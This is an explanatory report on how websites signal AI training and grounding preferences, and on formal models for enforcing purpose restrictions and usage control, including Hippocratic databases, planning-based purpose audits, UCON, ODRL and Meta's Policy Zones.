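OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* could be promising less than AIPREF's definition would suggest. That definition includes most fine-tuning, while OpenAI's term "foundational" training could mean only the large initial run. OpenAI may not intend this narrower meaning, and it has promised to publish details when it implements the signal. It also says its existing crawler controls will continue to apply, without explaining what happens if a site refuses training through the token but allows GPTBot. Sasson advises sites to keep the two settings consistent for now.

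### One line, different refusals

If a site opts out of AI training through the token and doesn't mention Google-Extended, Google plans to act as if the site had disallowed Google-Extended, according to a post by its search advocate John Mueller quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026). Google-Extended covers grounding as well as training, so a newspaper that writes "no AI training" for everyone would also disappear from grounded answers in Gemini.

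Mueller's post includes a way back, since sites that specifically allow Google-Extended remain eligible for those answers:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /

User-Agent: Google-Extended
Allow: /
```

But allowing Google-Extended also allows Google to train Gemini on the articles, so the newspaper still can't refuse training and keep grounding.

AI Overviews and AI Mode don't change in either case, because Google controls them through the switch in Search Console. The newspaper in the example wanted to refuse the overviews above Google's search results and had no objection to some of the answers readers get from an assistant. The token does nearly the opposite, removing the newspaper's articles from answers in Gemini and leaving them in the overviews.

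Microsoft's plans show that a search company can separate training from grounding. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a publisher that keeps its articles out of Microsoft's models but still lets Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite them. The grounding preference applies page by page, and grounding is allowed unless the site refuses it. An intermediate value, DisallowExtended, lets Microsoft use a page for grounding in its own products but not in Web IQ, the grounding service it sells to other businesses. Refusing training or grounding doesn't affect whether a page appears in Bing's ordinary search results.

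Microsoft also lets a site set the training preference for a single page, through a tag in the page or an HTTP header, and this setting overrides robots.txt. The health desk could therefore permit training on its vaccine guide despite the site-wide refusal. Under AIPREF's rule for combining statements, the refusal would still apply to the guide.

Until now, sites could opt out at Microsoft with NoArchive and NoCache, tags originally meant to stop search engines from showing a stored copy of a page. Microsoft will stop treating these tags as AI preferences on 1 March 2027. Sasson found that once Microsoft detects either new preference anywhere on a site, it disregards every NoArchive and NoCache tag still there. The shared token apparently counts as one of those new preferences, so a newspaper that adds it for Google could lose its existing opt-out from grounding at Microsoft. Sites that still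 use the old tags on 15 December 2026 can set a temporary grounding preference in Microsoft's dashboard for site owners, but it expires on 30 September 2027.

### Starting with training alone

Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, thinks Google and Microsoft left out the most useful part, a token for search. The two companies run almost the entire web search market, but they backed a token for training without proposing one for search. They could have made it easy for any site to declare that it allows search but not AI training. Cooper also points out that the industry has shifted its attention from training to what models do with content afterwards.

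Google argues that websites can benefit from the training definition now, while discussions about the rest of the vocabulary continue. It also says that publishers, civil society groups and regulators had asked for an industry-wide control on training. This is a fairly good reason to leave out grounding, since even the category's boundaries are disputed, but a weaker reason to leave out search, since the group had nearly agreed on that definition too. Still, a search token alone wouldn't help the newspaper much. It can already admit the search crawlers it knows by name, and allowing search doesn't refuse AI Overviews. The newspaper would also need a token for AI use to do that.

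The order matters more if the token becomes permanent. Kelley's draft is an individual submission with no formal standing, one of over a thousand that the IETF receives each year. The working group may adopt it, merge it into the attachment draft or do neither. Whatever the group decides, Cooper expects the token could become the de facto way to refuse training if the four companies support it and site owners rewrite their files. The companies would then have less reason to come back and address the uses that publishers now worry about most.

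### When the article leaves the site

All of these signals depend on where a crawler finds the article. Suppose another site republishes the newspaper's court story, with or without permission. A crawler that fetches the copy reads that site's robots.txt and receives that site's headers. If the site allows training, the crawler finds only that permission. Applying the most restrictive signal doesn't help, because the newspaper's refusal doesn't accompany the copy.

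A page can also lose its usage preference without being copied to a second website. Common Crawl's main archive files store each page with the headers the server sent, so a developer who trains on them could in principle find a Content-Usage header and respect it. But Common Crawl also publishes a version with only the extracted text, which omits the header. A preference in robots.txt is in a separate file from the page, so anyone who passes the page on also has to record the preference as it stood on the day of the crawl.

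Illyes and Thomson mention two remedies but don't define either in their draft. A publisher could embed the preference in the file itself, so that it travels with every copy. This would require a different method for each format, and some formats, such as plain text, have no standard place for a preference. Recipients would also have to support the method, or they won't see the preference.

The other remedy is a registry, a database that links an identifier for the content to a preference and to whoever declared it. A registry could cover copies on sites the newspaper has never heard of. But somebody would have to run it, and developers would have to check it before using anything they collect. It would also have to identify the article from three paragraphs that a reader has pasted into a forum.

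## Testing whether a use serves a permitted purpose: the formal models

Suppose a developer has stored a copy of an article together with the newspaper's refusal to allow training on it. Someone still has to decide whether the developer is using the copy for training, search or something else. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the early 2000s, mostly for personal data held by shops and hospitals. Their early systems put purpose labels on the data and on every request for it.

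### Purpose labels in a database

*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) uses the doctor's oath of confidentiality as a model for databases. Two of its ten principles are that a database should record why it holds each piece of a person's information and run only queries that fit the purposes that person agreed to.

In one example, Alice lets an online bookseller use her data only to complete her purchase, while Bob also wants book recommendations. Each customer's record therefore includes a list of permitted purposes, and each query is tagged with one purpose. A query tagged "recommendations" can read Bob's past orders but not Alice's. A separate table lists which staff and programs may read which fields for each purpose. When Mallory, a dishonest customer service employee, asks for credit card numbers under the purpose "purchase", the database rejects the query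 because only the program that charges cards may read them.

### The purpose tree

Ordinary access control specifies which user may do what to which data. Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, pointed out that privacy policies don't work like this. A typical policy says that a company will use customer data for billing, without saying who may read it. They arranged purposes in a tree, from general to specific, so that a policy could cover many uses with a few words. A hospital might have this tree for a patient's phone number:

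```
Any purpose
├── Care
│   ├── Treatment
│   └── Appointment reminders
├── Billing
└── Outreach
    ├── Health campaigns
    └── Fundraising
```

The intended purposes of the phone number consist of a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. Say the patient allows Care and Outreach but prohibits Fundraising. The access purpose is the purpose of a particular request. If A is the allowed set and P the prohibited set, a request complies when

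```
access purpose ∈ Descendants(A)
access purpose ∉ Ancestors(P) ∪ Descendants(P)
```

Every purpose counts as its own ancestor and descendant. The access purpose must be a descendant of an allowed purpose, and it must not be an ancestor or descendant of a prohibited one.

| Access purpose | At or below an allowed purpose? | At, above or below Fundraising? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminders | Yes, below Care | No | Granted |
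| Health campaigns | Yes, below Outreach | No | Granted |
| Outreach | Yes | Yes, above | Refused |
| Billing | No | No | Refused |

The rule refuses Outreach, even though the patient allowed it by name, because an employee who reads the number for outreach in general could use it for fundraising. The employee has to state a more specific purpose. The early AIPREF drafts had a similar case in `train-ai=y, train-genai=n`. The rule of Byun and colleagues would refuse a developer who declared only "AI training", but would allow one who declared "training a spam filter" if the tree included that purpose.

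Billing is refused here because the patient never mentioned it, whereas AIPREF's current vocabulary treats a use that the publisher doesn't mention as "unknown". A prohibition extends to every purpose below it, so a patient who prohibited "Any purpose" and then allowed Treatment would block Treatment too. To refuse everything except treatment, she should allow Treatment, prohibit nothing, and rely on the default to refuse the rest.

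### Taking the declared purpose on trust

The test compares two labels, so its result is only as reliable as the label on the request. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) has users supply that label by stating their purpose. The system then checks whether their role entitles them to it. An administrator can add conditions, for example that only marketing staff who send out service updates may state a given purpose, and only during business hours.

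A hospital could use this to stop a cleaner from claiming to send appointment reminders. But a receptionist who wants to give a patient's number to a friend can state "Appointment reminders" as her purpose and read the number. The system checks whether her role entitles her to that purpose, but not whether it is her real purpose, so this purpose-based permission still depends a good deal on identity.

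Agrawal and colleagues knew about this problem. In their example, Mallory gives up on the credit cards and decides to steal customers' email addresses. The labels don't stop her, because customer service reads those addresses every day to answer questions about orders. The researchers proposed a detector that compares each query with earlier ones by the same user for the same purpose. If customer service normally reads fewer than 1,000 records a day, the detector would flag a query for every registered customer, but it would miss the receptionist who looks up one number.

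Other researchers attached the labels to parts of a program or to whole sequences of work. In all these systems, somebody had to decide beforehand, by intuition, which actions served which purpose.

### Purpose as part of a plan

In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Tschantz, Datta and Wing offer a definition that could replace this intuition. They argue that an action is for a purpose if the agent chooses it as part of a plan to satisfy that purpose as well as possible. An auditor can then work out what someone with only the permitted purpose would have done and compare this with the log.

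Their main example is a doctor who takes an X-ray and sends the patient's record to his own private practice, which offers a special test for bone damage. The hospital allows this only for treatment. The doctor says he sent the record for treatment, but he also earns money from the test.

They model his situation as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe step-by-step decisions with uncertain results. It has five parts:

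- a set of states, such as "the X-ray is unclear"
- a set of actions, such as sending the record
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
- a reward for each action in each state
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The reward measures how well an action serves one purpose. Treatment and profit therefore have different rewards, while the other parts stay the same. The value of taking action a in state s is

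```
Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ t(s, a, s′) × V(s′)
```

Here r is the immediate reward, t is the probability of reaching state s′, and V is the most the doctor can expect to achieve from there. The sum covers all possible next states. In every state, an optimal plan chooses an action with the highest Q.

In the example, nine X-rays in ten show the problem clearly, and the doctor can make a diagnosis at once, with a reward of 12. If the X-ray is unclear, he has to send it to his practice, where the test leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. Sending has no reward of its own. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values for treatment are:

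| X-ray | Action | Calculation | Value for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Diagnose now | 12 | 12 |
| Clear | Send, then diagnose | 0 + 0.9 × 12 | 10.8 |
| Unclear | Send | 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 0) | 8.64 |
| Unclear | Stop | 0 | 0 |

A doctor who cares only about treatment refers the patient and sends the record when, and only when, the X-ray is unclear. If the log contains a clear X-ray followed by a referral, the referral wasn't for treatment. A referral after an unclear X-ray can be for treatment even if the test fails, but an approach that judges purpose by results would miss this.

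The discount penalizes useless actions that delay a reward, but not those that come after the last reward. The doctor could keep sending the record to his practice after the diagnosis without changing the total of 12. Tschantz and colleagues therefore reject an optimal plan if a shorter one does equally well. They don't require each action to be necessary. If either a specialist or an MRI scan would lead to a diagnosis, neither is necessary, but whichever the doctor chooses is still for the diagnosis.

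The verdict depends heavily on the auditor's numbers. The example assumes that a second opinion doesn't improve a diagnosis. If a second opinion raised the reward from 12 to 14, sending a clear X-ray would be worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, and the referral that broke the rule would be the best treatment. A doctor accused using such a model would presumably dispute this assumption first.

### What the auditor can conclude from a log

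If each referral earns a reward of 9 for profit and everything else earns zero, a doctor who wants only the money will send the record after an unclear X-ray, just as a doctor who wants only to treat the patient would. The log looks the same in both cases, so Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance. This doesn't trouble them much, since at worst the doctor has done the right thing for the wrong reason.

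What the auditor can establish depends on how the rule is phrased:

| Rule | The log fits no optimal plan for the named purpose | The log fits such a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment | Breach | Undecided |
| Not for profit | Compliance | Undecided |

A publisher's "no training" rule has the form of the second rule, so under the planning test an auditor might use a log to clear a developer but could never use it to prove a breach. At most, the auditor could identify actions that fit the forbidden purpose and none of the permitted ones. "Search only" has the form of the first rule, so an action that makes no sense for search would be a breach.

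AIPREF's definition of training partly avoids the difficulty because it describes an act. An auditor with access to the developer's systems can see whether someone used the article to modify a model's parameters, whatever their purpose. But whether a model counts as generative, or an application as search, still depends on what it is for, which the auditor has to infer from what people did.

The newspaper's server log is little help in identifying the purpose, since fetching the article is a sensible first step in a plan for search, training or grounding.

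An organisation can also run the planning test before anyone acts. Tschantz and colleagues simulated a regional medical records service whose rules let a doctor read records only for treatment. The doctor could either read the record of someone who might become a patient or study medicine in general. If that person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the next patient, reading the record was permitted only if it would improve their treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying would. The service could turn this result into a rule that doctors may not open a record unless they have reason to expect the patient. Staff could follow the rule without seeing the mathematics, and auditors could check it much more easily than a doctor's purpose.

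### Whether people mean this by "purpose"

Tschantz and colleagues also asked people how they understood purpose. They paid participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read four short stories about a hospital case worker who shares a patient's record with a specialist. The hospital's policy allowed this only for treatment. The stories varied the case worker's goal and whether the specialist succeeded. After discarding 20 participants who got basic facts of the stories wrong, the researchers had answers from 187:

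| Case worker's sole goal | Treatment succeeded? | "The policy was obeyed" | "It was not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the patient | Yes | 97% | 2% |
| Treating the patient | No | 95% | 4% |
| Reducing costs | Yes | 24% | 71% |
| Reducing costs | No | 17% | 79% |

The remaining participants didn't know. When the plan was to treat the patient, a failed treatment made almost no difference to people's answers. Most people saw a breach when the plan was to save money, even if the patient got better. This is good evidence against the earlier assumption that an action is for a purpose whenever it furthers that purpose, although about a quarter of the participants seemed to accept something like it.

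The researchers acknowledge that mentioning the case worker's plan in the stories may have encouraged participants to think in terms of plans. The stories also gave the case worker a single goal and told participants what it was, advantages that an auditor doesn't have.

### Two purposes at once

People often have several purposes. An earlier report on the same approach, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011), describes a man in Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington. The conference will pay for travel that is only for the lecture. Driving to either city is cheaper than flying, but he doesn't have time to drive to both, so he flies to both.

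The conference's auditor can object that he would have driven to Washington if it hadn't been for the meeting. His employer can object that he didn't need a flight to Washington to get to New York. An obvious test is whether he would have taken a flight if he had ignored one of the purposes. He wouldn't have in either case, so by this test each flight is for both purposes. The conference would then be paying partly for his trip to New York, which seems wrong. The report doesn't solve this. It suggests that he flew to Washington for the conference under the constraint that he also had to attend the meeting, but the model can't express that.

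Web crawling can make the test fail in the opposite direction. If OpenAI uses one crawl for both search and training, and would have fetched the article for either purpose alone, removing one purpose would not prevent the fetch, so under the test the fetch serves neither. An auditor would do better to examine each later use of the copy separately.

### Using information for a purpose

A database access log shows that someone saw information, but not whether they used it. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing extended their account to cover this difference. They consider an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. When the network looks up a visitor, the database returns the whole record, including gender, and the auditor wants to know whether the network used the gender field.

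The network can show one of three advertisements. Half the visitors are women and half are men:

| Advertisement | Reward for a woman | Reward for a man | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

If the network is allowed to use gender, it should look up the visitor and then show advertisement 1 or 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 when the record contains the gender, while showing advertisement 2 right away is worth 7.

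To determine how a compliant network would act, the auditor treats records that differ only in gender as identical and recalculates the best plan. Looking up the visitor is now pointless, and the network should show everyone advertisement 2. A log in which women get advertisement 1 after a lookup is inconsistent with the promise.

Since the network doesn't know the visitor's gender until it looks, the model has to be a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent starts with beliefs about the state and updates them as it learns more. Tschantz and colleagues use this model to define compliance in two ways. Under the cognitive definition, the network must actually ignore gender when choosing its plan, which an auditor who sees only its actions can't confirm. Under the behaviourist definition, its actions only have to match a plan it could have chosen while ignoring gender.

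The gap between them allows abuse. Suppose advertisement 2 comes in two equally good versions, and the network has to look up every visitor for some other reason. It could show one version to women and the other to men. Each choice is consistent with a plan that ignores gender, so the network passes the behaviourist test even though it sorts visitors by gender. The sorting doesn't improve its marketing, so it must have some other purpose, such as telling the advertiser each visitor's gender. An auditor could notice the pattern by comparing many visitors, but not from the log of a single visit.

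### Contextual integrity, which keeps the recipient in the rule

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity starts from the flow of information between people. In this theory, as Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) explain in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents built on language models, whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on its context and the norms that apply there, and secrecy is only part of the matter. A full description of a flow has five elements. For the patient's phone number they might be:

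| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Sender | The hospital |
| Recipient | A physiotherapist |
| Subject | The patient |
| Data type | Phone number |
| Transmission principle | The patient has agreed to a referral |

If the recipient is a drug company instead, the flow is no longer acceptable, even if the company promises to use the number only for the patient's treatment. An analyst using purpose-based access control would start from that promise, while one using contextual integrity would start from what people expect of a hospital and check whether this kind of recipient fits.

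The theory therefore keeps identity in the rule, but usually as a role, such as "a physiotherapist", instead of a particular person. This avoids the newspaper's problem of having to list every crawler by name. An auditor can use a log to check who received the data, and a professional register to check whether the recipient is a physiotherapist. This evidence is much firmer than the auditor's evidence about purpose.

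Adam Barth, Anupam Datta and others worked with Nissenbaum to turn the theory into a formal logic. Datta also helped develop the planning account. *Privacy through Accountability* reports that a logic of this kind could express the whole US privacy rule for health data, along with a US law on financial data. Its audit program works even with incomplete logs. The program can check conditions about time, for example, but it lists conditions about purposes and beliefs for checking by other means. For purposes, the paper uses the planning account.

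Purpose is thus again part of the transmission principle. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) treats rules about purpose and rules about relationships as special cases of contextual integrity. It proposes a system in which one person's AI agent can consult another person's records. The system considers the relationship between the two people and the stated purpose, then releases the smallest set of facts that answers the request. A cardiologist checking drug interactions wouldn't receive notes from psychiatric sessions. The purpose is still only declared, but someone who declares a false one gains less if the answer contains only what the declared task needs. The design can't prevent a language model that receives the facts from keeping them.

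Roles also become less useful when one company has several. Google runs a search engine, develops AI models and operates an assistant. A rule that articles may go to search engines covers Google, so the newspaper needs another rule for what happens to them inside the company. That rule could sensibly treat the transfer from Google's search index to the people who train Gemini as a separate flow with a different recipient, but the newspaper can't see that transfer.

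Contextual integrity also relies on shared norms, so it works best where people already agree on what is appropriate. Patients and doctors, for example, have had a long time to develop expectations about medical records. The theory is less useful for deciding what an AI company may do with an article, because publishers and AI companies are still arguing about that.

### Does the planning test carry over to language models?

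Tschantz and colleagues include an "artificially intelligent computer" among the agents their account covers. The basic idea applies quite well to an assistant with a narrow, declared task. If an agent says it is explaining one court ruling and then copies two hundred of the newspaper's articles, we can tell without a Markov decision process that most of those copies don't belong in a reasonable plan for that task.

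The full calculation, by contrast, requires a list of every relevant state and action, with probabilities and rewards. In the 2012 experiments, one audit of a model with 16,250 states took between 4 and 70 minutes on a small laptop. Computers are much faster now, but an agent that browses the web can encounter any page and type any text. Someone would also have to specify how much each action contributes to "explaining a court ruling".

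The test also assumes that the agent plans perfectly. Tschantz and colleagues admit that this standard is too high for people, and it is surely too high for a language model, which may open the wrong page or read three articles when one would do. An auditor applying an "only for" rule would mistake such poor planning for a violation, while an agent that pursued a forbidden purpose badly could escape detection under a "not for" rule. Other researchers have used similar models to estimate how probable each goal is, given what someone did. This approach would tolerate mistakes better, but it would give the auditor a probability instead of the proof that the strict test offers.

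A language model is easier to audit than a doctor in one respect, because its operator can run it again. The hospital can't send the same patient back with a clearer X-ray, but the operator of a chatbot can repeat a question with the newspaper's article removed from the retrieved material and see whether the answers change. The comparison would take many runs, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. It tests the use of information more directly than the planning model, which Tschantz and colleagues designed for auditors who can't get inside the system. It works for grounding, where the article is an input. To test training the same way, the developer would have to train another model without the article.

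An agent can also leave a more detailed log than a hospital does. Lahjouji and Colaco list the queries it writes, the rows it retrieves, the arguments it sends to tools and the notes it makes as it works. Those notes may include a plan, which an auditor could compare with the agent's actions. But the auditor should treat the plan as one more declared purpose, since it doesn't prove why the model acted as it did.

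An agent's memory also complicates purpose checks. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that earlier privacy methods dealt with stored data and single releases, whereas an agent may save information during one task and bring it up in another session. A check at the moment of access would cover only the first task.

Sometimes the forbidden purpose never appears in the agent's plan. When the man in the earlier example has an agent copy two hundred articles into a spreadsheet, he may not tell it that his firm wants to train a model. Every step the agent takes is then a good way to fill a spreadsheet, and an audit of its log would find nothing wrong, because the training happens later on the firm's computers.

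## Controlling data after it has been handed over

Once the firm has its spreadsheet of two hundred articles, the newspaper's refusal to allow training has an effect only if something on the firm's own computers enforces it. Ordinary access control can't do this, because it only governs whether the data is handed over. Usage control extends access control to what happens during and after access, including duties the recipient must fulfil.

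This section compares the main approaches using one example policy. Suppose the newspaper lets a chatbot company copy its court story and use the copy for grounding, but the company must delete the copy after 24 hours and may never train on it.

### The UCON model

Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, proposed a general model for such rules in 2004. Traditional access control starts from a table of who holds which right to which file, and a right stays in the table until somebody removes it. In UCON, the system decides whether a right exists when someone tries to use it, and it can change that decision while the use continues. The letters ABC stand for what the decision depends on:

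- Authorisations compare attributes of the user and the data, such as a reader's credit and the price of an e-book.
- Obligations are things somebody must do before or during the use, such as accepting a licence or keeping an advertisement open.
- Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or the location of a device.

Using the data can also change the attributes. A reader who spends her credit on one book may not have enough for the next. In another of Park and Sandhu's examples, only ten people may use a file at once. When an eleventh person asks for access, the system lets them in immediately and cuts off whoever started earliest. Park and Sandhu classify rules by what the system checks, when it checks and when it updates attributes, which gives 16 basic models that they consider useful in practice. Most traditional access control fits the simplest of these, in which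 the system checks once before access and doesn't update attributes.

In a slightly simplified version of their notation, the newspaper's policy might be:

```
BEFORE  allowed(company, story, ground) ⇒
            purpose(company) = grounding
            and the company has accepted the terms
        update: fetched(story) = time now

DURING  stopped(company, story, ground) ⇐
            time now − fetched(story) ≥ 24 hours

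AFTER   the company deletes the story

NEVER   allowed(company, story, train) ⇒ false
```

At nine on Monday morning, the company's retrieval program requests the story. It declares grounding as its purpose, which satisfies the authorisation, and the company has already accepted the terms, which satisfies the obligation. The program receives a copy, and the system records nine o'clock as an attribute of that copy.

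Whenever a user asks about the ruling that day, the program reads the copy again and the system compares the recorded time with the clock. (The clock is a condition and the recorded time is an attribute, though Park and Sandhu admit that these boundaries are "somewhat fuzzy".) At nine on Tuesday the program loses its right to use the copy, even if it is halfway through an answer. If the policy included a check for withdrawn permission, the newspaper could also end the use early, which it can't do by adding a new refusal to robots.txt.

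The model is much less useful for deletion. Its obligations apply before or during a use, when the system can still refuse access. Park and Sandhu call later duties, such as a monthly usage report, "global obligations" and leave them out of the core models. If the company keeps the story past Tuesday morning, the system can refuse its next request but can't control the copy the company kept.

The policy also has to specify what counts as the story. The Technical University of Munich's *Overview* of its later research notes that a downloaded picture exists as network packets, pixels and a cache file, among other forms. The court story would exist as a web page, extracted text, passages in an index and part of the prompt for each answer. Park and Sandhu would apply usage rules to anything created by exercising a right, such as the log that a music player keeps. On that view, the chatbot's saved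 answers need a rule too, and "delete after 24 hours" doesn't make clear whether they must be deleted.

Rules that apply continuously are hard to specify even without these questions. *Specifying a Usage Control System* identifies simultaneous events as one difficulty. For example, if two people request the last free place at the same moment, the system might check the count for both requests before updating it for either.

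### Duties that a provider can enforce, observe or only trust

Park and Sandhu don't settle who runs the checks. If the copy is on the chatbot company's servers, the program that has to end its use must also run on those servers, which the company controls. In *On Obligations*, Hilty, Basin and Pretschner observe that nobody can guarantee, when granting access, that the recipient will keep a commitment such as ending use, and that the data provider may never see whether the recipient does.

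*Distributed Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and Basin, 2006) sorts a data recipient's duties by what the provider can do to enforce them. A duty is controllable if the provider can make the recipient's system follow it, for example by releasing the data only to software that the provider trusts. It is observable if the provider can detect a breach and penalize it. The paper compares this to traffic cameras, which can't stop anyone from driving through a red light but let the police fine those who do. For any other duty, the provider can only get a promise and perhaps send a reminder.

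Their method turns an ideal policy into an enforceable one by looking for a control mechanism for each duty, then for a way to observe it. If neither exists, the provider weakens the duty until it can observe something. Applied to the newspaper's policy, this might give:

| Duty | How the newspaper could control it | What it could observe | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only for grounding | Release the story only to an approved retrieval program | The program's log | That nobody reuses the answers for something else |
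| Delete after 24 hours | Have the program erase its copy at the deadline | A record that the delete command ran | That no other copy exists |
| Never train | Approve only a program that can't export the text | An audit of the company's training data | That the audit covered all of it |

The deletion row follows an example from Pretschner and colleagues, who note that it is difficult to see whether data is really gone, but possible to show that the deletion command ran. They require that any breach of the weaker duty, here running the command, also be a breach of the original duty to delete. If the command never ran, the company hasn't deleted the story. But a company can run the command and keep a backup, so meeting the weaker duty doesn't guarantee that it has met the original one.

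They expected the first working systems in organisations such as banks, supermarket chains and the armed forces, where the infrastructure is easier to control and people are more likely to break a rule by accident than on purpose. Many AI companies might fit that description. An engineer who builds a training set from a badly labelled store of web pages may not know that the newspaper refused permission. But these methods offer much less protection against a company that has decided to train on the articles anyway.

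Rules that span several computers are also harder to enforce. Kelbert and Pretschner's *Decentralized Distributed Data Usage Control* gives the example of a document that no more than three employees may ever read. No single computer can check this alone, and reporting every use to a central monitor requires heavy communication. A chatbot company that stores passages in several data centres would have the same problem proving that it had deleted all of them.

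### The same policy in ODRL

Provider and recipient also need a common language for their rules. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) defines the one that has become the usual choice, the Open Digital Rights Language. Without its web addresses, the newspaper's policy might look like this:

```
{
  "@type": "Agreement",
  "assigner": "newspaper",
  "assignee": "chatbot-company",
  "target": "court-story",
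  "conflict": "prohibit",
  "permission": [
    { "action": "use",
      "constraint": [{ "leftOperand": "purpose",
                       "operator": "eq",
                       "rightOperand": "grounding" }] },
    { "action": "delete" }
  ],
  "prohibition": [
    { "action": "use",
      "constraint": [{ "leftOperand": "purpose",
                       "operator": "eq",
                       "rightOperand": "training" }] }
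  ],
  "obligation": [
    { "action": "delete",
      "constraint": [{ "leftOperand": "dateTime",
                       "operator": "lteq",
                       "rightOperand": "2026-12-08T09:00" }] }
  ]
}
```

The newspaper and the company have to agree on what "grounding" and "training" mean, perhaps by adopting AIPREF's definitions. The `conflict` line gives priority to the prohibition if one act serves both purposes. Without that line, a conflict between the rules would void the entire policy.

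The company may use the story only if it later deletes it. Attaching the deletion duty to the permission wouldn't express this, because ODRL treats such a duty as a precondition. In W3C's example, a listener has to pay five euros before playing a song. If the deletion duty worked the same way, the company would have to delete the story before using it. In W3C's deletion example, the duty is therefore a separate obligation of the whole policy, with a ten-euro payment to a charity if the deletion doesn't happen.

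Some software would need the permission to delete, even though the policy already requires deletion. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025) gives the language a formal meaning in which anything that a policy doesn't permit is prohibited. Under this reading, a company that deleted the story on time would break the policy if it lacked that second permission. Another formalisation, which the paper discusses, automatically permits any act that fulfils an obligation. Such differences matter because each system that uses ODRL has had its own way of evaluating policies. A W3C community draft on how such software should behave lets its users choose what happens when a policy neither permits nor prohibits an act, so it is also safer to prohibit training explicitly.

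### Checking a policy against a log

Salas and colleagues treat a policy as a database query over a log of events. For the newspaper's story, the log might be:

| Time | Action | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:05 | Use | Grounding | Permitted |
| Monday, 15:00 | Use | Training | Breaks the prohibition |
| Tuesday, 09:30 | Delete | None given | Permitted, but half an hour late, so it breaks the obligation |

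The query is reliable only if the log is complete. It reports a breach if the company deletes the story but forgets to record the deletion, and reports no breach if the company trains on the story without recording it. It also doesn't check whether the purpose column is accurate. A formal meaning can therefore settle an argument about what the policy requires, but the newspaper still has to rely on the company's account of what happened.

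The same methods are more useful before the handover, when a company can describe its intended use as a second ODRL policy. The newspaper's software then checks whether every use that complies with the company's policy would also comply with the newspaper's. A company passes if it offers to delete the story after 12 hours, but not if it asks to keep it for 48. The EU-funded project UPCAST uses an implementation by Salas and colleagues for negotiations in data marketplaces.

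Such comparisons are difficult because people can write the same rule in many ways. *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (Salas, Pareti and Konstantinidis, 2026) breaks policies down into simple rules that a program can compare one by one. The number of rules can grow exponentially with the number of attributes, so ten attributes with two possible values each could produce 1,024 rules. This isn't a problem for a policy as short as the newspaper's. But the method leaves out duties attached to permissions and the consequences of breaking a rule, so it couldn't compare the ten-euro payment.

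### Enforcement on the recipient's side

Lahjouji and Colaco describe "sticky" policies as usage constraints that travel with data from one organisation to another. In a common design, the provider encrypts the data and binds the policy to it, and a key service gives the key only to recipients who accept the terms. This would solve the problem of the republished court story, because a copy on another site would be useless without the key. But once recipients have decrypted the text, they can copy it without the policy. A newspaper with a free website also can't encrypt what it wants everyone to read, so sticky policies would suit only material that it licenses separately.

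Trusted hardware can extend control past decryption. Park and Sandhu thought control on the recipient's side required a trusted computing base, meaning hardware and software that the recipient can't quietly alter. They pointed to projects of the early 2000s such as Microsoft's Palladium. Some modern processors can isolate a program and produce signed evidence of which program is running. With such a processor, the newspaper could release its key only to a retrieval program that erases passages after 24 hours and cannot send them to a training system. Somebody would have to inspect that program and every update to it, and its answers would still leave the protected area.

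European data spaces rely more on agreement between the parties. The EU promotes them as a way for organisations to exchange data under common rules, and their developers have adopted ODRL for those rules. A carmaker and a supplier can agree on the permitted purposes before any data moves. This depends partly on identity, because the two companies know each other and can sign a contract. A crawler on the open web, by contrast, can fetch a page without negotiating with anyone.

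The most developed example within one company is probably Meta's Policy Zones. Meta (2024) reports that it previously checked permissions at individual points in its systems and mapped where data came from and went. This worked at a small scale, but engineers had to audit too many separate data stores. Policy Zones instead use information flow control, in which data carries a label, anything made from it inherits the label, and the system restricts where labelled data may go. If a chatbot company labelled the court story "no training" on arrival, the extracted text and the stored passages would also carry the label, and a job that assembles training data couldn't read them.

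The labels are hard to manage. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, lists "label creep" as a challenge. If the system labels whole tables, for example, one restricted column makes every other column restricted, and the label spreads to everything computed from them. Engineers also have to decide when a result no longer needs its label. A count of articles published per day reveals nothing that the newspaper wants to protect, but a summary of each article might. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025), a talk by another Meta engineer, is about early versions of the system and why some of their approaches didn't work.

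Meta (2025) says it now uses the technology "at scale" in the systems that process its stored data in large batches. This is good evidence that a large company can build purpose limits into its own systems, but it doesn't establish how much mislabelled data still gets through. The newspaper would also depend on the company to apply the right label.

### Training and the limits of revocation

If a label is missing and the story ends up in a training run, usage control can't undo the result. In UCON, the system can stop a program from exercising a right, and a developer can likewise halt a training run. But the completed steps have already changed the model's parameters, mixing the story's influence with that of millions of other texts, and deleting the file doesn't reverse those changes.

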